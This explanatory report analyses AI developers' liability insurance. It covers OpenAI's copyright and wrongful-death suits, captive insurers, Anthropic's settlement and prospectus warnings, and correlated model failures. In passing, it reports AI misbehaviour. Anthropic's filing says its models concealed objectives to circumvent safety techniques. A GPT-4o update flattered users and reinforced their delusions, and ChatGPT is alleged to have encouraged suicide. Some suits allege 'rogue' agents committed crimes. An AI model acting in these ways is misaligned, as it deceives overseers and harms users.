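The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, and more than a dozen authors sued OpenAI in September 2023. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a panel of federal judges sent a dozen similar cases to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main dispute is whether training AI models on copyrighted books and articles is "fair use", a legal rule that allows some copying without permission.

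In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide the question without a trial. They finished their written arguments in the authors' case in late November, and the court had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

OpenAI could well win. PPC Land (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice supports its fair use defence and that Meta won a similar case in June 2025, although the judge there described the evidence as thin. OpenAI could also win only in part. The Wikimedia Foundation argues that training was likely fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers likely is not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Authors also accuse OpenAI of downloading their books from pirate websites (Authors Guild, 2026), and that claim might survive a ruling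 that training itself is lawful.

If OpenAI loses, the damages will depend heavily on how the court counts the works infringed. US copyright law lets owners of registered works claim a fixed sum for each work, generally at least $750, without proving their losses. The news publishers want Stein to count each article, rather than each newspaper issue, as a separate work. The Times alone lists 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024, which at $750 each would bring the minimum to about $4.5 billion. Counting by issue instead, and assuming one issue a day over that period, there would be roughly 35,000 works and a minimum of about $27 million.

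OpenAI's reported cover would pay the smaller sum 11 times over but less than 7% of the larger one. Neither sum is a forecast. The court could award much more than $750 per work, and OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found in its training data only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works that the publishers list in total.

### Deaths and injuries

In April 2025, 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide after discussing his mental health with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed the product to foster psychological dependency, as Econofact recounts. That October, reporters compared OpenAI's insurance cover with the lawsuits the company faced, including the Raines' suit.

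Many more lawsuits followed in 2026. In June a Canadian mother alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents people suing technology companies, announced a suit over the death of a 15-year-old. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed her schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

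*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints filed on 13 and 14 October. Private plaintiffs brought five, and the attorneys general of eight states brought the rest. Florida had already sued in June. California's courts have grouped many of the earlier private suits into one coordinated proceeding.

General liability insurance exists to cover claims like the private injury suits. A standard policy without an AI exclusion could cover a death that a family blames on careless design. The payout could again depend on the number of occurrences. Suppose a policy pays up to $5 million per occurrence and $20 million a year, and ten families each win $2 million over the same design decision. The insurer would pay $5 million if a court treated the decision as a single occurrence, but the full $20 million if it treated each death as a separate one.

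The states' suits fit liability cover less well. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety and misusing children's data, and some allege that "rogue" AI agents committed computer crimes. In such suits, states usually seek civil penalties and orders to change the product, which liability policies often don't cover.

### How far $300 million would go

The table assumes that the reported $300 million is correct and that all of it is available for each loss. According to Econofact, a Florida jury awarded more than $240 million in 2025 over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Anthropic agreed the same year to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit. The $20 billion judgment is hypothetical.

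| Loss | Share covered | Left for OpenAI to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $240 million verdict | 100% | Nothing |
| $1.5 billion settlement | 20% | $1.2 billion |
| $20 billion judgment | 1.5% | $19.7 billion |

If the true limit were $100 million, the cover would pay about 7% of the settlement and 0.5% of the judgment. For losses of this size, the disagreement between the newspaper's sources hardly matters. It matters much more for the injury suits, since $300 million would pay for thirty $10 million settlements, while $100 million would pay for only ten. But a single verdict like Tesla's would use up 80% of even the higher limit. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that insurers have grown wary of such "nuclear verdicts".

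Investors have to cover most of what insurance doesn't pay, because the industry is being sued before it is profitable. OpenAI had raised about $60 billion by October 2025, according to Semafor, but it raised that money to build and run AI models. It is now trying to raise up to $20 billion in a new round, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). A $20 billion judgment would equal the maximum amount of that round.

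### How a captive works

The simplest way for a company to insure itself is to set money aside. According to Dey's summary, OpenAI considered doing this with investors' funds and also discussed a captive, a more formal arrangement.

To form a captive, the parent company sets up a subsidiary, obtains an insurance licence for it in a place such as Vermont or Bermuda, and gives it capital. The captive then sells the parent a policy, collects premiums, invests them and pays claims. In a year with few claims, the group keeps money it would otherwise have paid to an outside insurer. Oil and gas companies pioneered captives about 50 years ago to cover disasters such as oil spills. More than 6,000 captives now collect about $240 billion a year in premiums, according to Naik (2026), *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel ‘Explosive’ Growth*.

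In a bad year the group also bears the loss. Suppose the parent puts $200 million into its captive and buys a $250 million policy from it for a $100 million premium. If a court then orders the parent to pay $250 million, the captive pays and has $50 million left. The group is $250 million poorer, as it would have been without a captive.

The captive moves risk off its owner only if it buys reinsurance. Reinsurers generally deal with insurers rather than ordinary companies, so a captive would let OpenAI approach them directly. In the example, the captive might keep the first $50 million of any loss and cede the next $200 million. The same judgment would then cost the group $50 million plus the price of the reinsurance. Some reinsurers may like this arrangement because the group would bear the first $50 million itself, as it would with a retention. But they would be weighing the same lawsuits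 that have made other insurers cautious.

The tax benefit is also limited. A US company usually can't deduct money it has set aside for a lawsuit until it pays the claim, but it can deduct an insurance premium earlier. However, the tax authorities expect real insurance to shift and spread risk, and a captive that covers only its parent generally fails that test. Captives that insure many sister companies, or enough outside customers, can pass. An early deduction is also worth less to a company with no profits to tax. The premium cancels out in the group's accounts because one part of the group has paid another, and a probable loss still appears as a liability.

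Investors supply the money whether OpenAI sets it aside itself or puts it in a captive insurer. The main practical difference is that OpenAI has less control over money in a captive. If it set aside $500 million for lawsuits itself, it could spend that money on chips a month later. A captive has to keep enough capital to satisfy its regulator, which limits what the parent can take back and makes it more likely that the money will still be there when a claimant wins.

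### No sign yet of a captive

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a captive insurer by early December 2026. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Head of Insurance and Risk Management*, suggests that the company had not settled on one when it was hiring. The person hired would "establish" its global insurance function and lead the evaluation of captives, including whether one is feasible, where to license it and how much capital it needs.

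Even if OpenAI forms a captive, it might not use the captive for lawsuits over ChatGPT. Naik quotes an executive at the broker Marsh who expects "explosive growth" in captives that cover AI data centres, including construction and property risks. The advertisement mentions infrastructure as well as "emerging AI-related exposures".

OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public could eventually settle the matter, since companies that do so must describe their main risks. OpenAI filed its first papers confidentially in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so anything in them about insurance is not yet public. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not rush. EconoTimes now expects the sale in the first half of 2027.

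### Can anyone insure a lawsuit that has already begun?

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, so a claims-made policy that OpenAI bought in 2025 would almost certainly exclude that suit. Any cover would have to come from policies that OpenAI held when the newspaper sued. Many claims-made policies also treat later claims over the same conduct as part of the first claim. An insurer could therefore argue that the publisher Ziff Davis's April 2025 suit against OpenAI also falls under the 2023 policy and must share what remains of its limit.

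A few specialist insurers do cover the outcome of pending lawsuits, with premiums based on the chance of losing. If OpenAI had a 30% chance of losing $5 billion, an insurer would need a premium of more than $1.5 billion to cover the whole loss. OpenAI might reasonably prefer to keep that money and bear the risk itself.

Comparing the $300 million with the existing copyright suits is therefore a little misleading, because they are more like a debt of unknown size than a risk OpenAI failed to insure. New cover for "emerging AI risks" may not apply to them. The injury suits are a better test of the insurance market. The deaths behind the existing suits have already happened, but OpenAI could still want cover for next year's claims, and insurers have to guess how many there will be and how much juries will award.

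The report best supports calling developers "uninsurable" in the sense that insurers offer too little cover for what a developer could owe. Insurers evidently sold OpenAI some cover, so they were willing to insure it at some price. Kalinich's remark about capacity is also consistent with this meaning, but it does not establish that the losses would be too large for insurers and reinsurers to bear together.

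The shortage of cover is weak evidence about how dangerous AI models are. In the copyright suits over training, people at OpenAI chose what to copy, and the publishers would have the same complaint if the models worked perfectly. The shortage also doesn't reflect the worst outcomes that people fear from AI. Levine (2025) joked in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, published the day of the Financial Times report, that nobody will pay if AI wipes out humanity, because no humans will be left to sue. An insurer can therefore ignore extinction when deciding how much cover to sell OpenAI, however likely it thinks extinction is.

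## Anthropic's copyright settlement and the warning in its prospectus

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has already settled a large copyright suit and gone public. In September 2025 it agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, partly from its own funds. In the prospectus for its November 2026 share sale, it warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe involving AI.

### How the settlement reached $1.5 billion

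Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books to train its AI model, Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, as was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites to build a permanent library, and Alsup did not accept that fair use excused this. The settlement therefore concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, a complaint the authors could have made even if it had never trained a model on them.

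The seven million pirated copies led to far fewer claims, because many were duplicates and Alsup limited the class action to books that had a standard identifying number and whose owners had registered the copyright in time. The two sides estimated that about 500,000 books qualified, and $3,000 for each comes to $1.5 billion. The final list had about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,100 each before lawyers' fees. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, and it could pay in instalments over two years.

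A jury could have awarded between $750 and $150,000 per book, with the highest sums reserved for wilful infringement. For 482,000 books, the total would have been between about $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic's lawyers warned the court of "unprecedented and potentially business-threatening statutory damages", according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. The warning was reasonable, because Anthropic had raised only $32 billion from investors by October 2025, Semafor reports, and even a 5% chance of losing $72 billion is an expected loss of $3.6 billion.

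### Who paid

Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that some of the $1.5 billion settlement would come from Anthropic's own funds. A year later, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance had not fully paid for the settlement. Neither statement shows whether insurers paid most of the money or very little of it.

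General liability insurance would have been little help, because it covers copyright infringement only in advertisements. An errors and omissions or media policy might cover copyright more broadly, but the insurer could argue that Anthropic knew it was using pirate sites. It could then refuse to pay under an old rule against covering deliberate wrongdoing, which applies whether or not AI is involved.

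The suit may also matter for directors' insurance. Abrams (2025), head of claims at the insurer Baleen Specialty, suggested that both the case and its settlement could indicate that directors may be liable. For example, investors might sue the people who approved the downloads.

### What Anthropic told investors about insurance

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, the Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for liabilities from AI incidents, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026).

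Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have enough capacity to cover the harm that a catastrophic AI-related incident could do (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that insurers may lack the expertise.

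The warning about Anthropic's own policies is routine. Companies of every kind tell investors that their insurance may fall short, and Anthropic could have written the same words whether it had $100 million of cover or $2 billion. It is also unsurprising that no single insurer could cover a catastrophe, since Merck needed 26 policies to insure its property alone.

The claim about the whole industry is more striking because it describes losses too large for private insurers and reinsurers to bear even together. But Anthropic qualified it with "potentially" and "may", and the sentence gives no size or probability for the catastrophe. Without a size, the claim is hard to dispute, since a large enough war or pandemic would also exceed what private insurers could pay.

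Whether cover becomes easier to get also depends on whether insurers lack expertise or capacity. A lack of expertise should ease as they see more claims, as it did in cyber insurance, but experience won't help much if the losses are bigger than their capital. Anthropic mentioned both possibilities, so its warning doesn't show which one explains the lack of cover.

Another passage in the filing suggests why expertise may be slow to develop. Nolan reports that Anthropic said its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". An underwriter estimating how likely Claude is to cause serious harm would have to rely partly on those measurements. More claims data would help underwriters assess common errors, but it might be of little use in assessing a model that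 behaves well until it causes a disaster.

### Promises to customers

Sellers reports that the filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are contractual promises to cover someone else's losses with no maximum. AI developers commonly promise to defend business customers against copyright suits over a model's output and to pay any settlement. Anthropic has offered such protection since the start of 2024.

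Suppose a model reproduces passages from a publisher's textbook, and the publisher sues 400 of the developer's customers and settles with each for $500,000. The developer owes $200 million. With a cap of $100,000 per customer, it would owe $40 million.

The developer's insurance may not cover its promise to customers. Liability policies often exclude liability that a company has taken on by contract and would not otherwise have had. The insurer could accept that the developer must pay for its own copying but refuse to pay for that promise.

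The water heater retailer from earlier would get nothing from such an indemnity, because its buyers complained about a nonexistent rebate, not copyright. It could try to recover its $1.2 million from the developer of the model behind its chatbot, but the contract might limit the developer's liability for bad advice to the fees paid over the previous year, while leaving its liability for copyright claims unlimited. If those fees were $60,000, the retailer could recover at most 5% of its loss.

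These limits bind only the parties that agreed to them. Suppose a logistics company's AI agent deletes a port's loading schedule, which costs the port $5 million. The port never signed the developer's contract, so it can sue the developer for the full amount, but it would have to show that the developer was legally at fault. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, Anthropic warned investors that agents acting for users could expose the company to large claims, and that it was uncertain how far its contracts would protect the company.

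### The cost of directors' insurance

Sellers also reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance. Going public can by itself explain much of the increase, because investors who buy newly issued shares can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If a misstatement made the shares fall 25% below the offer price, damages could be about $20 billion.

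A shoe company that raised $81.3 billion would face a similar risk, so the higher cost is little evidence of the dangers of AI. But an exclusion like Berkley's, which removes cover for claims over statements about AI, would affect Anthropic more than a shoe company, because almost everything important that Anthropic tells its investors is about AI.

### How much a risk factor proves

The SEC does not vouch for what companies write about their risks. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries a warning that no regulator has judged whether the filing is accurate.

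Companies also write risk factors to protect themselves. Courts often reject investors' claims over an optimistic forecast that proved wrong if the company gave a specific warning beside it. Anthropic particularly needed such warnings because the main statutory protection for forecasts does not apply to a company's first public sale of shares. Lawyers have good reason to describe the worst case, since investors can sue if they lose money because a company hid a risk, but not if they stayed away because it exaggerated one.

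Legal liability makes some parts of a risk section more trustworthy. A company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against Google's parent, Alphabet, to proceed partly for this reason. Alphabet had warned that security problems could harm its business but had not told investors about one it had already found in its social network Google+. Anthropic would have taken a similar legal risk if it had said only that its insurance "may" fall short, when it had already paid part of a $1.5 billion settlement itself.

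The settlement shortfall and the uncapped indemnities are good evidence about Anthropic's position because they are existing facts that investors could check in a lawsuit. The statement about the whole insurance industry is a prediction that would be very hard to prove false.

The length of the risk section is a poor guide to how serious the risks are. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, and calls them the wildest in history. But the filing from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose products nobody expects to threaten civilisation, has 50,400 words of risk factors.

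In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document, Mowshowitz (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Mills and accuses Anthropic of downplaying the danger. They could both be right, because the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with what some of Anthropic's people have said. Nolan reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher left Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives".

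These statements made it difficult for Anthropic's lawyers to leave the subject out. Before the public filing, the website The State of AI argued that playing down the risk might be the more dangerous choice, because one of Anthropic's senior safety researchers had publicly said otherwise. The passages on existential risk could therefore reflect sincere concern, legal caution, or both, and they add little to what Anthropic's leaders had already said in public.

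Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to people other than investors. A prospectus is a poor place to look for those risks, because harm to outsiders matters to shareholders mainly when it costs the company money through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. If Claude contributed to a disaster but nobody could hold Anthropic liable, the company's shareholders might lose relatively little.

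### How insurers and lawyers reacted

The head of cyber insurance at Liberty called the warning "a signal", according to Insurance Business' *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic 'Existential Risk' Alert Could Rock Insurance Market* also treats the warning as a message to insurers still trying to understand AI.

Insurers probably could not learn much from the warning. By the end of July they had already filed thousands of exclusions for generative AI, and Aon's Kevin Kalinich had said a year before the prospectus that the industry lacked enough capacity to cover model developers. Anthropic knows what cover is available largely from brokers and insurers, so its warning may partly repeat their views rather than independently confirm them.

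The legal effects may be more important. Lucas (2026), in *Anthropic warns its AI could end humanity*, expects litigants to cite the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". They could do so in several ways:

- An injured person could use it as evidence that Anthropic foresaw serious harm, which would help in a negligence suit. A warning this general would not show that Anthropic foresaw the particular accident.
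- An insurer could argue that Anthropic already knew about a loss when it bought its policy. This argument looks weak, because knowing that disasters are possible is different from knowing that one is under way.
- A policyholder could use it, as Merck used its insurers' knowledge of cyberattacks, against an insurer that renews a silent policy in 2027.

### Which losses Anthropic could pay itself

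Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before it sold shares, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), an amended filing from the day before it set the price, shows the company selling about 97% of the shares on offer and existing shareholders selling the rest. If that split held, Anthropic received about $79 billion of the $81.3 billion raised, before bankers' fees, which brought its total to roughly $210 billion.

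Anthropic's reported losses make it look poorer than it is. EconoTimes reports revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes as Anthropic's shares rose in value, and that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. That revenue is about $185 million a day.

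The table compares four losses with these sums, assuming that insurance pays nothing. The second and fourth losses are hypothetical.

| Loss | Share of $210 billion | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion copyright settlement | 0.7% | 8 days |
| $20 billion judgment | 10% | 108 days |
| $72 billion, the maximum for the pirated books | 34% | 13 months |
| $1 trillion catastrophe | 476% | 15 years |

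When Anthropic agreed to the settlement, the sum was nearly 5% of all the money it had ever raised. Anthropic could now pay that sum many times over, so a shortage of insurance for copyright suits is a much smaller problem for it than it was in 2025, even if insurers are no more willing to cover them.

The larger judgments would be harder to pay than the table suggests, because Anthropic has promised much of its money to others. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, more than four times the $210 billion. It can spread that spending over years and cover some of it from future revenue, but a $72 billion award could still force it to renegotiate with suppliers.

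Anthropic could also sell more shares. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, puts its value at $1.5 trillion, so new shares worth 1% of the company would raise about $15 billion, enough for ten such settlements. This would work well after a copyright defeat if customers still wanted Claude. But if Claude caused a catastrophe, customers might leave and the share price might collapse just as victims began to sue, while Anthropic would still have to pay for computing power. An outside insurer's capital would not depend on Anthropic's reputation, so even a very rich developer has good reason to want catastrophe cover.

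## One model failure, thousands of claims

Anthropic could pay for most of its models' mistakes itself, but most businesses that build products on those models could not, and many of them rely on the same insurers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the insurance industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's misfiring AI agent. He said it could not absorb an AI provider's mistake that caused a thousand losses at once.

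The comparison depends on the size of each loss. A thousand losses of $500 million would total $500 billion. That is nearly half the surplus (assets minus liabilities) of all US property and casualty insurers, which Trout puts at about $1.1 trillion. But a thousand losses of $500,000 would total no more than the single loss Kalinich considers bearable.

More generally, he told Reinsurance News that insurance relies on "uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools". Aon was still warning of systemic losses from AI in November 2026 (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

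### Six tests of insurability

Researchers often judge whether a risk is insurable using criteria that Berliner published in 1982. Leung and colleagues condense his eight criteria into six and apply them to several AI risks. The table gives their ratings for a hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact, and for the failure of a foundation model that many businesses share.

| Criterion | Hallucination | Shared model failure |
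|---|---|---|
| The loss is accidental | Met | Met |
| Insurers can estimate how often it happens and what it costs | Met | Partly met |
| Policyholders' losses are independent of each other | Met | Not met |
| The largest possible loss has a bound | Met | Not met |
| Insurers and customers can agree on a premium | Met | Not met |
| Policyholders don't cause the loss deliberately or grow careless once insured | Met | Met |

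The case of the water heater retailer, whose chatbot promised 300 buyers a nonexistent rebate, fits the hallucination column fairly well. The retailer did not intend the error, and the number of heaters it sells limits the loss. Suppose the company behind the model releases a faulty update, and chatbots at thousands of retailers begin promising nonexistent rebates in the same week. The error is still accidental, but the retailers' losses are no longer independent.

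The ratings for hallucination look generous. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that none of the AI insurance products they studied has a published claims history, so it is unclear how well insurers can estimate these losses. It is also doubtful that the losses are independent if the model itself tends to invent rebates, because other retailers' chatbots built on it will do the same. The two columns can therefore describe the same defect, one as it affects a single shop and the other as it affects an insurer's whole portfolio.

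The ratings for a shared failure look too harsh in two places. Leung and colleagues say the possible loss is unbounded because the number of businesses using the model keeps growing. However, each insurer decides how many policies to sell and how high to set their limits. If it sells 10,000 policies with $1 million limits, it cannot owe more than $10 billion a year, apart from defence costs. They also argue that customers would never pay a premium that reflected the largest correlated loss. But each year's premiums only need to cover the expected loss, the insurer's expenses and a return on the capital it keeps for bad years, so whether customers can afford them depends on the size of those amounts.

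### How correlation raises the price

An insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. It should expect 100 claims, or $100 million. To see how far the total is likely to stray from that, statisticians use the variance of the number of claims:

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

Here n is the number of policies, p is the chance that each one produces a claim, and r is the correlation between any two policyholders' claims. The correlation is 0 if the claims are independent and 1 if the two policyholders always either both claim or both don't. The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent claims, and the factor in brackets adjusts it for any correlation between each policyholder's claims and those of the n − 1 others.

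With independent claims, the variance is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 99. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 10 claims, or $10 million. With a correlation of 0.1, the bracketed term is about 1,001, and the standard deviation rises to about 315 claims, or $315 million.

A correlation of 0.1 may sound small. In this example it means that if one policyholder claims, the chance that any other given policyholder also claims rises from 1% to about 11%. Much weaker correlations also matter:

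| Correlation | Expected claims | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $10 million |
| 0.001 | $100 million | $33 million |
| 0.01 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 0.1 | $100 million | $315 million |

Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's results steadier. With a million independent policies, the standard deviation of total claims would fall from 10% of expected claims to 1%. With a correlation of 0.1 between policies, it would stay at about 315%, however many the insurer sold.

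This uncertainty affects the price because insurers need capital to survive bad years. European rules, as Trout explains, require them to hold enough to get through all but the worst year in 200, a 99.5% confidence level. If claims were independent, the insurer would need about $127 million to meet that standard. Premiums should provide the first $100 million, leaving about $27 million to come from capital.

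When claims are correlated, the capital an insurer needs depends on how the bad years arise. Suppose the shared model fails badly once a century. In that year about 3,230 of the 10,000 policyholders claim, and in every other year about 68 do. The average is still 100 claims a year and the correlation is 0.1, but the insurer needs about $3.1 billion of capital. If investors want a 10% annual return on that capital, the insurer has to charge about $31,300 per policy on top of the $10,000 for expected claims. With independent claims, the extra charge would be about $270. Correlation therefore roughly quadruples the total price, even though each policyholder is no more likely to suffer a loss.

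Some businesses might pay $41,300 for $1 million of cover, but many would not. So even in this example, the risk is expensive to insure rather than strictly uninsurable.

A rarer, larger failure can produce the same correlation. If the model failed once in 250 years and about half the policyholders claimed, the insurer would owe roughly $5 billion. But a test based on the worst year in 200 could miss that failure and require very little extra capital. Insurers therefore need to know how often a shared model fails and how many customers each failure harms, but AI models are too new for anyone to have a long record of either.

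### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The market for foundation models is concentrated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments. Kalinich is one of the report's 37 authors, so the report is not independent support for his view.

An insurer may not spread its risk much by selling to customers of all three providers. That would require the providers' models to fail at different times and in different ways, and several studies suggest that models often make the same mistakes.

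*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of tests and 71 on another. Models often chose the same wrong answer. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models made more similar errors, so errors may become more alike as models improve.

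Two later studies also found that different models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

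An insurer should not put 0.77 into the formula above, because the correlation between two policyholders' claims is likely to be far lower than the correlation between two models' answers. The researchers gave every model the same questions, whereas a retailer's chatbot and a hospital's chatbot rarely get the same question.

The studies matter more for customers who do similar work. If a new tax deduction takes effect and every leading model misreads it, thousands of accountants could give the same bad advice in one season, whichever provider they use. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a similar warning from research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen. A misconception that models have shared for years should produce a steady flow of claims that insurers can include in their prices, but a new law or a faulty update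 is more likely to cause very large losses in a single year.

Claims can also be correlated without a shared model. Trout and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of the cloud computing on which AI agents run, and that one appeal ruling could expand the liability of many AI users at once. Unexpected changes in the law helped bring the US general liability market close to collapse in the 1980s. *The insurability of AI-related risks* (2025) finds that new European rules could help insurers assess AI but could also make losses harder to foresee by adding legal uncertainty.

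### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The failure was close to what Kalinich fears, since one supplier's mistake hit thousands of businesses within hours, although AI did not cause it.

Trout and colleagues estimated the US economic loss at tens of billions of dollars. Insurers bore only a small part of it. Many companies had no cover for a supplier's outage, and those that did usually had to bear the first several hours of lost income themselves. Soon after the outage, the analytics firm CyberCube estimated that it would cost cyber insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Even the top of that range is only about three times the single loss that Kalinich considered bearable.

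The cyber insurance market coped well with the CrowdStrike outage, and prices were still falling in 2026. Leung and colleagues say their view of shared models would be wrong if a provider's failure caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting insurance. The outage doesn't settle the question, because CrowdStrike is not an AI provider, but it suggests that a failure can hit thousands of companies without overwhelming their insurers.

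An AI failure could be harder to contain than the CrowdStrike outage. Crashed computers are easy to notice, and CrowdStrike withdrew its update the same morning. If a model sometimes recommended the wrong dose of a drug, the errors might go unnoticed for months, and patients could sue for years afterwards. The insurer would then owe damages for injuries, which may cost much more than a few days of lost income.

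### Limits, differences and backups

Insurers already have ways to reduce their exposure to a shared failure. Trout and colleagues describe two, limits in the tens of millions of dollars and exclusions for large outages at model providers, and call them blunt but effective. These methods protect the insurer by leaving the policyholder to bear the losses that the policy no longer covers.

Policy limits contain an insurer's total loss only if the insurer also monitors how many policies it sells. The single-occurrence rule does not combine claims from different policyholders, so if one faulty update hits 10,000 retailers, each retailer still has its own limit.

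An exclusion for model failures may be hard to enforce. To deny the water heater retailer's claim, the insurer would have to show that the false rebate came from the underlying model rather than from the retailer's own instructions or out-of-date documents. Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the customer's questions on the underlying model alone and checking the material the retailer added. They warn that such an exclusion is effectively unenforceable unless customers keep detailed logs.

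Differences between customers also reduce the correlation. A defect in a model's medical knowledge harms a business that uses the model to advise patients, but not one that uses it to sort invoices. Businesses also add their own filters and human checks. If the once-a-century failure in the earlier example added claims from only 5% of policyholders instead of about 32%, the correlation would fall from 0.1 to 0.0025. The bad year would cost about $600 million instead of $3.2 billion, and a policy would cost about $15,000 instead of $41,300.

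Businesses can also switch models. According to Trout and colleagues, most companies that build AI applications keep a backup model from another provider ready. A backup protects well against an outage, provided the other provider can handle the extra demand when everyone switches at once. It protects much less well against bad advice, because a business won't switch until it notices the problem, and the backup may give the same wrong answer.

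### Has a correlated AI loss happened?

As of early December 2026, insurers do not appear to have suffered a large correlated AI loss. Allianz's *AI Risk* is subtitled "Rising fast, but losses still lag behind". Leung and colleagues knew of no event large enough to force governments and insurers to create a joint scheme. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread between AI agents, but Trout and colleagues report that none has produced a major loss.

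Smaller incidents have shown how such a loss could begin. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering. Many users found that it agreed with them too readily, sometimes reinforcing their delusions, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The change reached a huge number of people at once but did not cause a wave of insurance claims by businesses that used the model.

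Injured users might in any case sue OpenAI rather than those businesses. Ten thousand lawsuits against one developer can exhaust its cover, but apart from defence costs, its insurers owe no more than the limits they sold. The problem Kalinich describes arises when the same failure also produces claims under thousands of other companies' policies.

### Catastrophes

A loss can hit many policyholders at once without being catastrophic. If a faulty update costs 10,000 shops $20,000 each, the total is $200 million, which the insurance industry could easily pay. A single company's model could also contribute to a disaster that involves few policyholders but is so large that the company's own insurance covers almost none of the damage.

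Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance. The largest known policies, for businesses such as airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions, and Trout reasons that a company with several such policies could reach only the low tens of billions. The estimate is an informed judgment based on the largest existing insurance programmes, and Trout did not calculate what insurers could afford. Twenty billion dollars is less than 2% of the US insurance industry's surplus.

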